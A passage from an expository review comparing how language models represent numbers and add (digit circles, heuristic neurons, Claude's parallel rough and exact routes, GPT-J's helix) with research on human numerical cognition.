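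on a circle of its own. For 375, the hundreds digit should be at 108°, the tens digit at 252° and the units digit at 180°. On numbers the probes had not seen in training, they recovered every digit correctly about 91 percent of the time in Llama and 92 percent in Mistral. Probes for the digits of the same numbers in other bases rarely got above 20 percent, although base 5 did somewhat better. A probe that tried to place the whole number on one large circle was right less than 1 percent of the time.

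A circle for the tens digit matches the way people write numbers, because 40 and 49 share a point on it and 39 is a full step away. On a wave with a period of 100, 39 and 40 are next to each other, and 49 is some way from 40.

Mistral keeps track of digits, as expected of a model that receives them one at a time. Llama receives 375 as a single token, with nothing to mark it as three hundreds, seven tens and five units, so it has to learn this in training. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) reports that OLMo-2, which also uses one token for each number up to 999, reached 90 percent accuracy on two-digit arithmetic 6.6 times sooner when numbers were split into single digits. Building place value into the model's representation of whole-number tokens helped about as much, but added little when the tokens were already digits.

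Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses the circles. They gave it problems such as "375+0=" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to that digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Moving the 7 in 375 should therefore produce 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in only 10 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. Editing the number along a straight line instead produced the intended number less than 1 percent of the time. These results suggest that the circles affect the output, but Llama probably also holds the number in other forms, or passes some of the information on before the edited layer.

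Representing a number digit by digit may protect a calculation from noise. If a network stored 120 as a single quantity, an error of 1 percent could turn it into 121. If it stored each digit as one of ten well-separated points on a circle, the same error would leave every digit unchanged. But when a digit is wrong, the answer can be far off. For 132+238+324+139, which is 833, Levy and Geva found that answers like 633 or 823 were more likely than 831 or 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of Llama's wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last.

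### Why models converge

Fu and colleagues found that many kinds of language model represent numbers with periods of 2, 5 and 10, but that models with the same periods can differ in whether a number's last digit can be read from them. They trained several networks of about 300 million parameters each on the same ten billion tokens of text. One was a transformer and another was an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM had the stronger wave with a period of 10, but a simple probe could read a number's last digit from the transformer about 87 percent of the time, and from the LSTM no more often than by guessing.

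A strong wave shows only that numbers ending in 7 differ on average from numbers ending in 8. If the numbers within each group are spread widely enough, the groups overlap and a simple probe can't separate them. Fu and colleagues prove that this can happen no matter how strong the wave is. Their result weakens any argument that a model calculates with waves just because it contains them. Zhou and colleagues' argument is safer because they also removed the waves and saw the model fail.

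When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random, keeping only how common each number was, the transformer still developed the waves, but the probe could no longer read the last digit. When they kept sequences of numbers intact but moved them into unrelated texts, the probe identified the digit correctly about 36 percent of the time. When they left the numbers in place but limited the model's context to one number at a time, the probe was correct about half the time. A useful representation of numbers seems to depend both on the words around them and on which numbers occur together.

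Networks can also learn such a code from arithmetic alone. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. Each token of the total is then a sum modulo 1,000, apart from any carry, and the networks learned remainders for 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. Networks trained on numbers up to 999, where each operand and total is a single token and no sum wraps around, learned no consistent code. Networks that learned to add in base 15 developed remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead.

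These results support both sides of the dispute. The circles appear in more than one network, and nobody teaches children to use them. But their periods come from base ten, the notation people use, so they are partly a product of human arithmetic.

### The same number from text and from a picture

A person who works out that a sum is 52 has the same answer whether they read the sum in a book or on a blackboard. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, asked whether this also holds inside Google's Gemma4-12B, which accepts text and images. They gave the model additions and subtractions with answers up to 99, as text or as a picture of the text. For each combination of operation and format, they searched a late layer for 22 directions that control the answer. Copying the activity along these directions from one run into another changed the second run's answer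 to match the first's in 69 to 86 percent of cases.

Directions found in one format, text or pictures, did not work well in the other. Even for the same operation, they recovered only 53 percent of the effect. After the researchers rotated and rescaled the differences between numbers to fit the other format, the directions recovered 91 percent. The model thus arranges numbers in nearly the same pattern for both formats, but the pattern points in different directions and is about a third smaller for pictures.

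This shared pattern might only reflect the digit that the model is about to write, which would be the same either way. To rule this out, Juan and colleagues separated the nine directions that determine the next digit from the other 13. When the model was about to write 52, they replaced the activity along the 13 directions with activity from a run whose answer was 57. The model still wrote 5 first, but the digit it wrote after that was 7 in 78 percent of cases. Gemma had therefore worked out both digits before writing either, much as a person usually knows the answer is fifty-two before saying "fifty".

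The study also shows that circles matter more in some models than in others. Of the 22 directions, the 11 that best matched Fourier features recovered 23 percent of the effect in Gemma and 84 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers looked at answers in a late layer, so circles might matter more in Gemma earlier, while it is adding. But we can't assume that findings about GPT-2-XL hold for newer models.

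### The mental number line

Most of the evidence about people comes from a simpler task than addition, deciding which of two numbers is larger. *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (Wang and Varma, 2026) describes three effects. People are faster when the numbers are further apart, so 1 and 9 are easier to compare than 1 and 2 (the distance effect). For a given distance, they are slower when the numbers are larger, so 8 and 9 are harder than 1 and 2 (the size effect). The ratio effect combines the two, since people answer faster when the ratio of the larger number to the smaller is higher. The ratio is 1.125 for 8 and 9, 2 for 1 and 2, and 9 for 1 and 9.

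Psychologists explain these effects by a mental number line on which larger numbers are closer together. If each number sits at its logarithm, the distance between $m$ and a larger number $n$ is

$$\log n - \log m = \log\frac{n}{m}$$

so it depends only on their ratio. On such a line, 10 is halfway between 1 and 100. *Number Representations in LLMs* cites experiments in which young children and people with little schooling placed numbers roughly in this way, while schooling made the spacing more even.

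Neuroscientists have found neurons that could support a mental number line. In 2003, Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller reported that some neurons in monkeys respond most strongly to a particular number of dots and less to numbers further away. The responses fit a compressed scale better than an evenly spaced one. In 2018, Esther Kutter and colleagues recorded single neurons in epilepsy patients doing simple calculations, using electrodes implanted in their brains to monitor seizures. Some neurons responded most strongly to particular numbers of dots, and a separate group responded most strongly to particular numerals.

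This separation fits the idea that people represent numbers in several ways. In Stanislas Dehaene's triple-code model, as Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) summarise it in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, we represent numbers as digits, words and quantities on the number line, in different brain systems that exchange information. In Dehaene's account, we use quantities to compare and estimate, words to recall arithmetic tables, and digits to do written calculation and judge whether a number is odd or even. The bilinguals who could transfer estimates but not exact sums between languages are part of the evidence for this account.

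People also treat the digits of a number separately. They take less time to decide that 57 is larger than 42 than to decide that 62 is larger than 47, although both pairs are 15 apart. In the first pair, the larger number has both the larger tens digit and the larger units digit. In the second, the larger number has the smaller units digit. Nuerk, Weger and Willmes reported this unit-decade compatibility effect in 2001. If people only placed each number as a whole on a mental number line, the units digits should not interfere.

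The effect suggests that people, like Llama, represent each digit separately. But Llama's digit codes are circular, and on a circle 9 is next to 0 and 7 is neither larger nor smaller than 2. For the units to interfere as they do, people must represent them as larger or smaller, at least while comparing numbers. People might still use a circular code for something else, but the effect is not evidence of one.

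### Looking for the number line in models

*Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge, 2023) describes an early attempt to test a language model like a participant in a psychology experiment. The model was GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. The researchers measured its confidence in the right answer instead of its response time, which did not depend on how hard the question was. When they asked directly which of two numbers was larger, GPT-3 was too certain for any differences to show. When they first assigned the numbers to x and y and then asked about x and y, its confidence grew with the distance between the numbers. This effect did not appear with letters of the alphabet, and it was reversed with months of the year. The researchers could not tell whether GPT-3 had developed something like a number line or was imitating patterns in human writing.

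Later studies examined the activity inside models. Hu and colleagues put the numbers 1 to 9 into sentences about quantities, comparisons, sums and other topics, and measured how similar a model's activity was for each pair of numbers. They treated greater similarity as the counterpart of a slower response in people. Google's BERT and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math both showed strong distance and ratio effects. The size effect was consistent in BERT but varied with the topic in Qwen2.5-Math. Representing numbers on a circle could not alone explain the distance effect, because on a circle of ten points, 1 is nearer to 9 than to 5.

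Qwen2.5-Math also separated odd and even numbers along a direction almost perpendicular to the one for size. Digits and number words occupied separate regions, but the numbers were arranged similarly in both. This is reminiscent of the triple-code model, in which people use digits and words as different codes for the same quantities.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) examined how Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B represent numbers up to 1,000. In every layer examined, the distances between the representations fitted a compressed scale, where larger numbers are closer together, better than an evenly spaced one. *Number Representations in LLMs* had found the same compression with one method of analysis but not consistently with another. Cacioli suggests that brains and models might both compress numbers because small ones are much more common. He confirmed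 that small numbers are more common in a large sample of web text, but did not test whether changing their frequencies would remove the compression.

He found no sign that the scale left periodic patterns unexplained. This seems to contradict the studies of circles, but his choice of numbers could hardly reveal a circle for the last digit. Of the 17 numbers above 9 in his test, 16 end in 0 (the exception is the number 15), so such a circle would put nearly all of them at the same point.

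Cacioli also tested whether the models compare numbers as people do, with questions such as whether "three dozen" is more than "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75 percent when the larger number was 1.05 times the smaller to 89 percent when it was three times as large. He estimated that Llama needed a difference of about 20 percent to tell two numbers apart reliably, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 36 percent. People need a difference of 10 to 25 percent. The estimate was similar for Qwen but 53 percent for Mistral, even though Mistral has the same compressed scale.

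Cacioli shifted Llama's activity along the direction for size. In an early layer, this affected the model's comparisons four times as much as a random shift did, but in a late layer it had hardly more effect than a random shift. The compressed scale, the most human-looking pattern in the model, was clearest in the late layers, so the experiment did not show that this pattern affects Llama's answers. Cacioli shifted activity along only one direction, however, so late layers may use size in a way he missed.

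Llama also differs from people in how it compares numerals. Levy and Geva gave it pairs that differ in a single digit, such as 121 and 171. It chose the wrong number in 6 percent of cases when the units differed, 3 percent when the tens did and 8 percent when the hundreds did. If Llama had a human distance effect, it should have made by far the most errors when the units differed and the fewest when the hundreds did. Llama may therefore rely more on size for phrases like "three dozen" and more on digits for numerals. The triple-code model describes a similar division in people, but people still show a distance effect when they compare numerals.

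*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* found more evidence that written digits affect how models represent numbers. In six models, the gaps between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100 were wider than a smooth scale predicts, but the same test found little or no effect around 15 and 150. People's response times also jump at multiples of ten when they compare two-digit numbers. The findings differ somewhat because the models' gaps occur where numbers gain a digit, while people's jumps include places where only the tens digit changes.

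Models' ratings of how similar two numbers are depend on both the numbers' size and how they are written. Across six models in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, distance on a compressed number line explained about 61 percent of the variation in the ratings. Adding the number of characters that must change to turn one number into the other raised this to 73 percent. Telling the models to treat the inputs as whole numbers reduced the influence of the characters but did not remove it.

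The shared number line is weaker evidence of similar arithmetic than it may look. Wang and Varma note that networks trained only to recognise objects in photographs also develop distance, size and ratio effects for groups of dots, even though those networks can't add. Many systems that deal with quantities seem to acquire a compressed scale. For addition, the more relevant similarity is that people and language models both combine a sense of size with separate information about digits.

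### Remainders in the brain

The circle for digits is the part of the models' number representation that has no known counterpart in human arithmetic. A simpler related pattern, the wave with a period of 2, has an obvious counterpart, since people know whether a number is odd or even. For waves with other periods, the closest parallel comes from research on how animals find their way.

Grid cells are neurons that become active when an animal reaches any one of many regularly spaced points in its surroundings. They produce the doughnut-shaped patterns of activity that Scott Alexander compares with the helices in Claude. Because a single grid cell responds in many places, its activity alone isn't enough to identify the animal's location. In *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Position* (2008), Ila Fiete, Yoram Burak and Thomas Brookings proposed that groups of grid cells with different spacings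 together encode position as a set of remainders, one for each spacing.

Suppose a rat runs along a track, and one group of cells has a spacing of 30 cm and another a spacing of 50 cm. At 110 cm, the first group signals a remainder of 20 and the second a remainder of 10. No other whole number of centimetres below 150 gives both remainders. With more groups, the code can cover distances far greater than any one spacing. If the rat runs another 20 cm, each group adds 20 to its remainder and wraps round if necessary, without having to pass a carry to another group. The new remainders, 10 and 30, identify 130 cm.

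This is modular addition, with a separate circle for each spacing. If Fiete and colleagues are right, brains use the kind of code that seems foreign in a transformer, and for some of the same reasons. But their proposal is about how an animal represents its position in space, and it doesn't show that people use grid cells, or remainders of any kind, to add 36 and 59.

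## Lookup tables and rules of thumb in language models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons to find the steps language models take from the operands to the total. They concluded that the models combine many small rules of thumb, which the paper calls a "bag of heuristics", rather than follow a general procedure or recall whole sums from memory.

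### Finding the neurons that matter

Nikankin and colleagues studied the open models Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They gave the models no extra training in arithmetic and no worked examples, only bare problems such as "226−68=". The problems covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and whole-number division, with operands up to 300 and answers that fit into one token. Llama 3 8B, the source of the main results, got 97 percent of additions right, while GPT-J got only 23 percent right. The researchers looked for circuits using only problems that a model answered correctly, so their account of GPT-J covers a minority of its sums.

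Researchers found each circuit by activation patching between pairs of unrelated problems, such as 21+17 and 226−68. MLP layers had most of the effect. Addition needed only six attention heads, while multiplication needed 20. Three of these heads matter for every operation, and each copies a different token to the end of the problem: the first operand, the operator or the second operand.

The researchers then replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity and calculated what they call faithfulness:

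$$F = \frac{s_{\text{circuit}} - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

Here $s$ is the right answer's score divided by the highest score of any token. The researchers measured $s_{\text{circuit}}$ with only the circuit intact and $s_0$ with every component at its average. Faithfulness was 0.96 across the four operations. A right answer that comes a close second still counts almost in full, so this doesn't mean the circuit gets 96 percent of problems right.

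A circuit that includes whole MLP layers is still very large. In Llama 3 8B, probes could read the answer only at the last token, and only from about the middle of the network on. The researchers therefore patched the neurons in those later MLP layers one at a time. Keeping the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5 percent of the total, was enough for high faithfulness. Each operation had its own set of important neurons, but any two sets overlapped considerably.

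### What the neurons respond to

When the researchers plotted each neuron's activity against the two operands, many of the patterns were easy to recognise. They sorted them into five types:

| Type of rule | The neuron responds when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the answer lies in an interval | the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | an operand or the answer leaves a certain remainder | the answer is a multiple of 8 |
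| Digit pattern | an operand or the answer has certain digits in certain places | the total has a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | both operands are the same | any number minus itself |
| Several results | the answer to a division is one of a few unrelated numbers | the answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

Neurons that respond to both operands often raise the scores of the matching answers directly. For example, the neuron for a 6 in the tens place raises the scores of 164, 163, 464 and 363. Neurons that respond to only one operand tend to pass information on to later layers instead.

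No single rule is enough to identify an answer. Suppose that for 226−68, one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another raises the scores of answers with a 5 in the tens place, and a third raises the scores of answers that end in 8. Many numbers fit each rule, but only 158 fits all three, so it gets the highest combined score.

To label the neurons, the researchers compared each one with a long list of possible rules. If a rule covered 500 problems, for example, they took the 500 problems that activated the neuron most and counted a match if at least 60 percent of them fit the rule. By this standard, 91 percent of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers drew up the types of rule after looking at the neurons, each neuron had many chances to match, and a neuron could pass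 even if 40 percent of the problems that activated it most did not fit the rule. The researchers acknowledge that their types reflect what people find recognisable.

### How much the rules explain

Two ablation experiments tested whether the labels describe how the neurons affect the model's answers. In the first, the researchers switched off all neurons with a given label, such as those that respond to an even first operand. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, on problems the rule covered, and by less on other problems. The model still got most of the covered problems right, partly because other rules support the same answer and partly because some neurons fail to respond to problems their rule covers.

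For each problem in the second experiment, the researchers worked out which rules applied, switched off the neurons that best fitted those rules, and checked whether the answer changed. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons matched to rules that didn't apply. In Pythia, switching off 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

The labels therefore predict which neurons a problem depends on. But neither experiment replaced the neurons with the simple rules in their labels to see whether the rules alone would give the right answers. Some of the model's accuracy may come from details of the neurons' activity that the labels leave out.

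The rules also do little to explain why the model sometimes fails. In a sample of 100 problems, the ones it got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones it got right, the opposite of what we would expect if it failed because too few rules covered a problem. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer, which Nikankin and colleagues consider the main cause.

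Pythia's developers published copies of the model saved during training, so the researchers could follow how the rules developed. The final set emerged gradually. At each earlier stage, the neurons that would belong to it accounted for an average of 79 percent of the rules' total contribution. The small transformer for modular addition, by contrast, first memorised its sums and then replaced the memorised answers with a circuit. However, the earliest copy of Pythia the researchers examined was already fairly good at arithmetic, so they could have missed a method it used earlier.

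The paper's evidence doesn't fully support its title. Most neurons in the small transformer also respond to a simple repeating pattern and support many wrong answers along with the right one, but together they carry out one formula. Listing what individual neurons in Llama respond to can't rule out that they work together in a similar way. Remainders and ranges can also form a reliable method if they leave only one possible answer, as they do for a person who works out 27+48 by remainders.

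*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* avoids part of this problem by starting from the task instead of the neurons. It sets out several accounts in advance, including the correct rule for comparing two quantities, and tests which one best predicts a model's answers. A sum of rules of thumb predicted them best. However, this result only covers comparing quantities, and the paper presents it as a ranking of high-level descriptions.

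### Digits, words and code

A person who knows that 6 and 9 make 15 can use this fact in a plain sum, a story about apples or a line of computer code. Language models are less consistent. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) report that Llama 3 8B got 75 percent of a set of multiplications right when they were written in digits, 97 percent in Python code and 65 percent as word problems. They were investigating whether a model uses different neurons for each format.

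The researchers ranked the neurons in three Llama models separately for each format. The lists overlapped most when limited to the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, so the most important neurons are also the most likely to serve all three formats. They then replaced the activity of all neurons except the shared ones in the later MLP layers with averages. For addition and subtraction, the shared neurons were enough to keep performance close to that of the full model. Removing only the shared neurons badly damaged performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

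Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 percent of failed multiplications. Copying random neurons' activity corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that the model uses the same circuit when it fails, but in a different state.

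The repairs are better evidence that the two formats share an output than that they share a method. Both runs had the same answer, and the copied neurons are in the layers that write it, so the experiment may have copied a nearly finished answer. That would not show that the model reaches the answer by the same steps in both formats.

The neurons' labels were similar across formats but often not identical. For addition, 54 percent of the shared neurons followed exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats, and the average across all four operations was 31 percent. Between pairs of formats, the kinds of rule assigned to a neuron overlapped by 75 percent on average. Many more of the addition neurons responded to properties of the total, such as its digits, than to properties of an operand. A neuron that responds to the total depends on both operands, and neither study traces how earlier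 parts of the network combine them.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of Claude's MLP layers from a large set of features, only a few hundred of which are active at any one token. For a given prompt, they could then calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the activity of later ones. The resulting map describes a stand-in for Claude, so they checked it by changing features in Claude itself.

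To see what the features do, researchers gave Claude all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign on a square grid, with one operand along each side. A feature for one operand, such as "the second number is near 59", appears as a stripe. A feature for the total appears as a diagonal, because sums with the same total, such as 36+59, 37+58 and 38+57, lie on the same diagonal. A feature that depends on the last digits of both operands appears as evenly spaced points.

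For 36+59, the map contains two main routes that operate in parallel:

1. On the rough route, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This in turn feeds into a feature for totals near 92.
2. On the exact route, a feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds into one for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. This feeds into a feature for totals that end in 5.

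Another route has intermediate precision. The routes feed into features for totals that end in 95, which raise the score of the answer.

An estimate of 92 is wrong, but it still leads to the right total because the nearest number ending in 5 is 95. In general, combining an estimate with the right last digit gives the right total if the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85 instead, an error of exactly 10, which is the kind Zhou and colleagues often found in other models.

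Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) contrasts this method with two simpler possibilities, a huge memorised table of sums and the method taught in school. A complete table for numbers up to 99 would need 10,000 entries, while a table of last digits needs only 100. The school method would need a carry, but the steps the researchers traced don't include one. The rough route computes the tens without it.

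### Testing the two routes

If the routes are separate, disrupting one should leave the other mostly intact. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the activity of chosen features, a stronger change than switching them off. Reversing the features for an operand ending in 6 weakened the whole exact route but barely changed the rough one. Claude confidently answered 98, which was about the right size and wrong only in the last digit. Reversing the rough features for both operands weakened the rough route but not the exact one.

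The experiments show that one route controls the last digit and the other the approximate size, but they don't predict exactly what Claude will answer when one route fails. For example, the 8 in 98 matches the last digit of 9+9, as if Claude had used the remaining 9 twice, but the researchers warn against reading too much into this. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, since 6+6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91.

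Reversing the feature that joins 6 and 9 made Claude spread its probability over a range of about five numbers instead of switching to one wrong answer. We would expect this from a model that still has a fairly good estimate but has lost the information that picks out one number within that range.

Ameisen and colleagues found the same kinds of connection when they looked beyond this one sum. Features for operands feed into features for particular combinations, which feed into features for totals. Almost none of the features represents the complete answer until the last few layers. They describe the method as "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program", which broadly agrees with Nikankin and colleagues. But Ameisen and colleagues' map also shows an order in which the rules apply, which the term "bag of heuristics" leaves out.

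### Why the model needs a table

Ameisen and colleagues use the term "lookup table features" for the features for particular digit combinations, such as a 6 with a 9. They argue that a network built like this can't easily do without them.

Before the nonlinear function, the input to a feature is a sum of separate contributions from the two operands. If $g(a)$ is the contribution of the first operand and $h(b)$ that of the second, the input is $f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b)$, leaving out a constant. It follows that

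$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. Now suppose we want a feature that is active only when the total is 5. It must be active for 1+4 and 2+3, so both terms on the left must be positive. But then at least one term on the right must be positive too, and the feature will also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, which is wrong.

A feature for a single pair avoids the problem. A feature for 6+9 can respond only when both digits are present, because it needs both contributions to become active and doesn't have to cover any other pair. Later layers can then add up the features for 6+9, 7+8 and every other pair whose total ends in 5. The table is therefore a step toward a general feature for those totals.

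People memorise the table of one-digit sums because recalling an answer is faster than counting. The model has a similar table, but if Ameisen and colleagues are right, this is partly because its components can't detect a total in one step.

### The same table in other texts

The lookup table feature for 6 and 9 is active in prompts such as "36+59=". Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for other places where it is active and found that many were not explicit sums.

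One prompt was a list of academic references that ended with volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so each volume's year is 1959 plus its number. A model can predict the year by adding 36 to 1959, numbers that again end in 6 and 9. The map for this prompt contained five features from the simple sums, along with others for journals founded around 1960 or in a year that ends in 0.

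To test whether the feature for 6 and 9 contributes to the prediction, the researchers replaced it with the one for 9 and 9. Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the features supply the last digit. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations. Each observation lasted about 38 or 39 minutes, and one had started 6 minutes past the hour, so the next number was likely to be 45.

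Claude can also use the table for a step in a longer calculation. Given a line of code that multiplies 4+5 by 3, it correctly continued with 27. By default, the features for 4+5 make the answer 9 more likely. When the text shows that a multiplication follows, they also activate features that use the 9 as an intermediate result.

These examples make it unlikely that Claude only memorises sums it has seen. It has memorised small sums, but it applies them to new numbers and in texts that never mention addition. The swap from 1995 to 1998 is better evidence of reuse than the repairs in Llama, because the researchers changed one identifiable step and correctly predicted how the answer would change.

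### Is this how people do it?

Lindsey and colleagues point out that many people have also memorised the one-digit sums, and that the rest of Claude's method differs somewhat from the standard methods. But people also add in other ways.

In *Decade effects in mental addition* (2025), Neth and Payne asked adults to add up lists of numbers in their heads. Lists were easier if they contained numbers that make a round total, such as 7 and 3. When participants had some choice about which number to add next, they chose an order that made the additions easier. This differs from the school method, but participants still worked through exact steps one after another.

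Even the memorised table differs from a person's. A person who recalls that 6 and 9 make 15 knows both the last digit and the ten to carry. The feature in Claude represents only that the total ends in 5, so the tens have to come from the estimate of the total.

People can estimate, but not always in the way Claude does. Ganor-Stern (2016), in *Solving Math Problems Approximately*, asked children and adults to judge whether the answers to large multiplications were above or below a given number. The children tended to rely on a rough sense of size without calculating, while the adults tended to round the numbers and multiply. Claude's rough route falls between these strategies because it combines approximate numbers but doesn't appear to round them to convenient values first.

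Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten is too imprecise for 36+59, as it was for 27+48. A person who wanted to combine an estimate with the last digit would need a closer estimate, and might find it easier to work out the exact answer.

In *Categorical and continuous*, Klein, Willmes and colleagues (2010) partly tested whether people use this shortcut. They showed 17 men sums such as 27+48 and asked them to choose between two answers. The wrong answer differed from the right one either by 2, with the same tens digit, or by 10, with the same last digit. The men took longer to reject answers that were off by 10. If they had a good estimate early on, those answers should have been easier to reject, because a good estimate is enough to choose between 75 and 85, while choosing between 75 and 77 requires something more exact.

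This is consistent with people working out the last digit first and then the tens, as in the column method. Klein and colleagues also found that response times rose by about 44 ms for each unit in the sum of the last digits, so people seem to process the last digits separately, as Claude does. The experiment was small, and choosing between two answers isn't the same as producing one. But estimating should have been especially useful for choosing, and the participants don't seem to have relied on it.

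People could use Claude's method, for example by adding 27+48 with a table and an estimate, but these studies don't show that adults normally use an estimate in place of the carry.

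## Addition by rotation in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied the shape that operands form inside a model and what the model does to that shape when it adds. The search for rules of thumb started instead from individual neurons and features, such as those that respond to totals ending in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that language models add by a version of the Clock, a procedure of adding angles that researchers first found in small transformers trained on modular addition.

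### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. After GPT-J's first layer, part of the residual stream at a number's token repeats every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and another part rises almost in a straight line as the number grows. A point that goes round a circle while also moving steadily forward traces a helix, like the thread of a screw. They therefore describe the stream at the number $a$ as

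$$h_a \approx C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

$B(a)$ has nine entries: the number $a$ itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods. The matrix $C$, which the researchers fit to the model's activity, turns them into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the length of GPT-J's residual stream. They chose the period of 100 partly because it is strong in the data and partly because people count in base ten.

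If a model adds by rotation, each circle can deal with 36+59 separately:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Numbers at that position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

Addition on one circle doesn't require a carry from another. The numbers 94 and 96 are only 3.6° from 95 on the circle with a period of 100, but the circles with shorter periods rule them out.

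To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first operand, replaced the stream's activity at that operand's token, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. Copying in the real activity for the right operand raised the score by 8.34 in the best layer, and copying in the nine-entry helix raised it by 7.21. The circles without the straight line raised it by 6.83, and a smooth curve with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to 80 percent of the numbers also worked for the rest, but one fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect.

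These results are good evidence that GPT-J's addition relies on the circles and that the straight line contributes little. But the helix doesn't capture everything GPT-J represents about numbers. For dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$, the helix did worse than the nine directions along which the model's activity varied most. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers separately, since the straight line breaks off at 100.

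### From two helices to one

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds in four steps:

1. It represents each operand as a helix at the operand's own token.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the total.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Few of the model's components take part in addition. Patching 20 of its 448 attention heads gave about 84 percent of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20 mainly move the operands, five help output the total, and four do some of both. About 1 percent of the neurons were enough to get 80 percent of the sums right. The inputs to these neurons rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When the researchers replaced the inputs with formulas made of waves with these periods, the neurons performed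 about three quarters as well as with their real inputs.

The third step, which would make this the Clock, is the least certain. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix for each operand and one for the total, but could not isolate the calculation that combines them. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities for adding angles. It could also use something like the Pizza, which gets the same result from the midpoint of the two operands, or a table that gives the right position on each circle for every pair of inputs. The evidence for Llama is weaker still. Its operands fit the helix well, but a helix for the total accounts for less of what happens at the last token, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method.

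Kantamneni and Tegmark tested why GPT-J would use circles when it also represents numbers along a straight line. They fitted a line to the model's numbers and tried adding with it. The fit explained 99.7 percent of the variation along the line, yet for totals below 100 this method got fewer than 20 percent of sums right, compared with more than 80 percent for GPT-J itself. Tiny errors in position are enough to turn 95 into 94 or 96. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare this with people, who prefer decimal digits to a slide rule for the same reason, and they even describe decimal digits as a kind of helix, with periods of 10, 100 and so on. The comparison holds for precision, but the procedures differ, because the tens in column addition depend on a carry from the units, while the model computes the result on each circle separately.

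GPT-J's mistakes also differ from those of someone adding in columns. Of its wrong answers that were numbers, 46 percent were too low by 10 and 28 percent were too high by 10. A forgotten carry can explain only the low answers, and even those were no more common when the sum required a carry. The errors more likely come from the last step, where GPT-J's scores for possible answers peak at intervals of ten, so 85 and 105 also score highly when the answer is 95. The scores also slightly favour smaller numbers, which would explain why low answers are more common than high ones.

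### Six months after August

Months are a good test of whether a model calculates by moving round a circle, because earlier work had found that language models represent them as a circle, with December next to January. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by adding numbers instead of going halfway round the circle. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, all within one forward pass.

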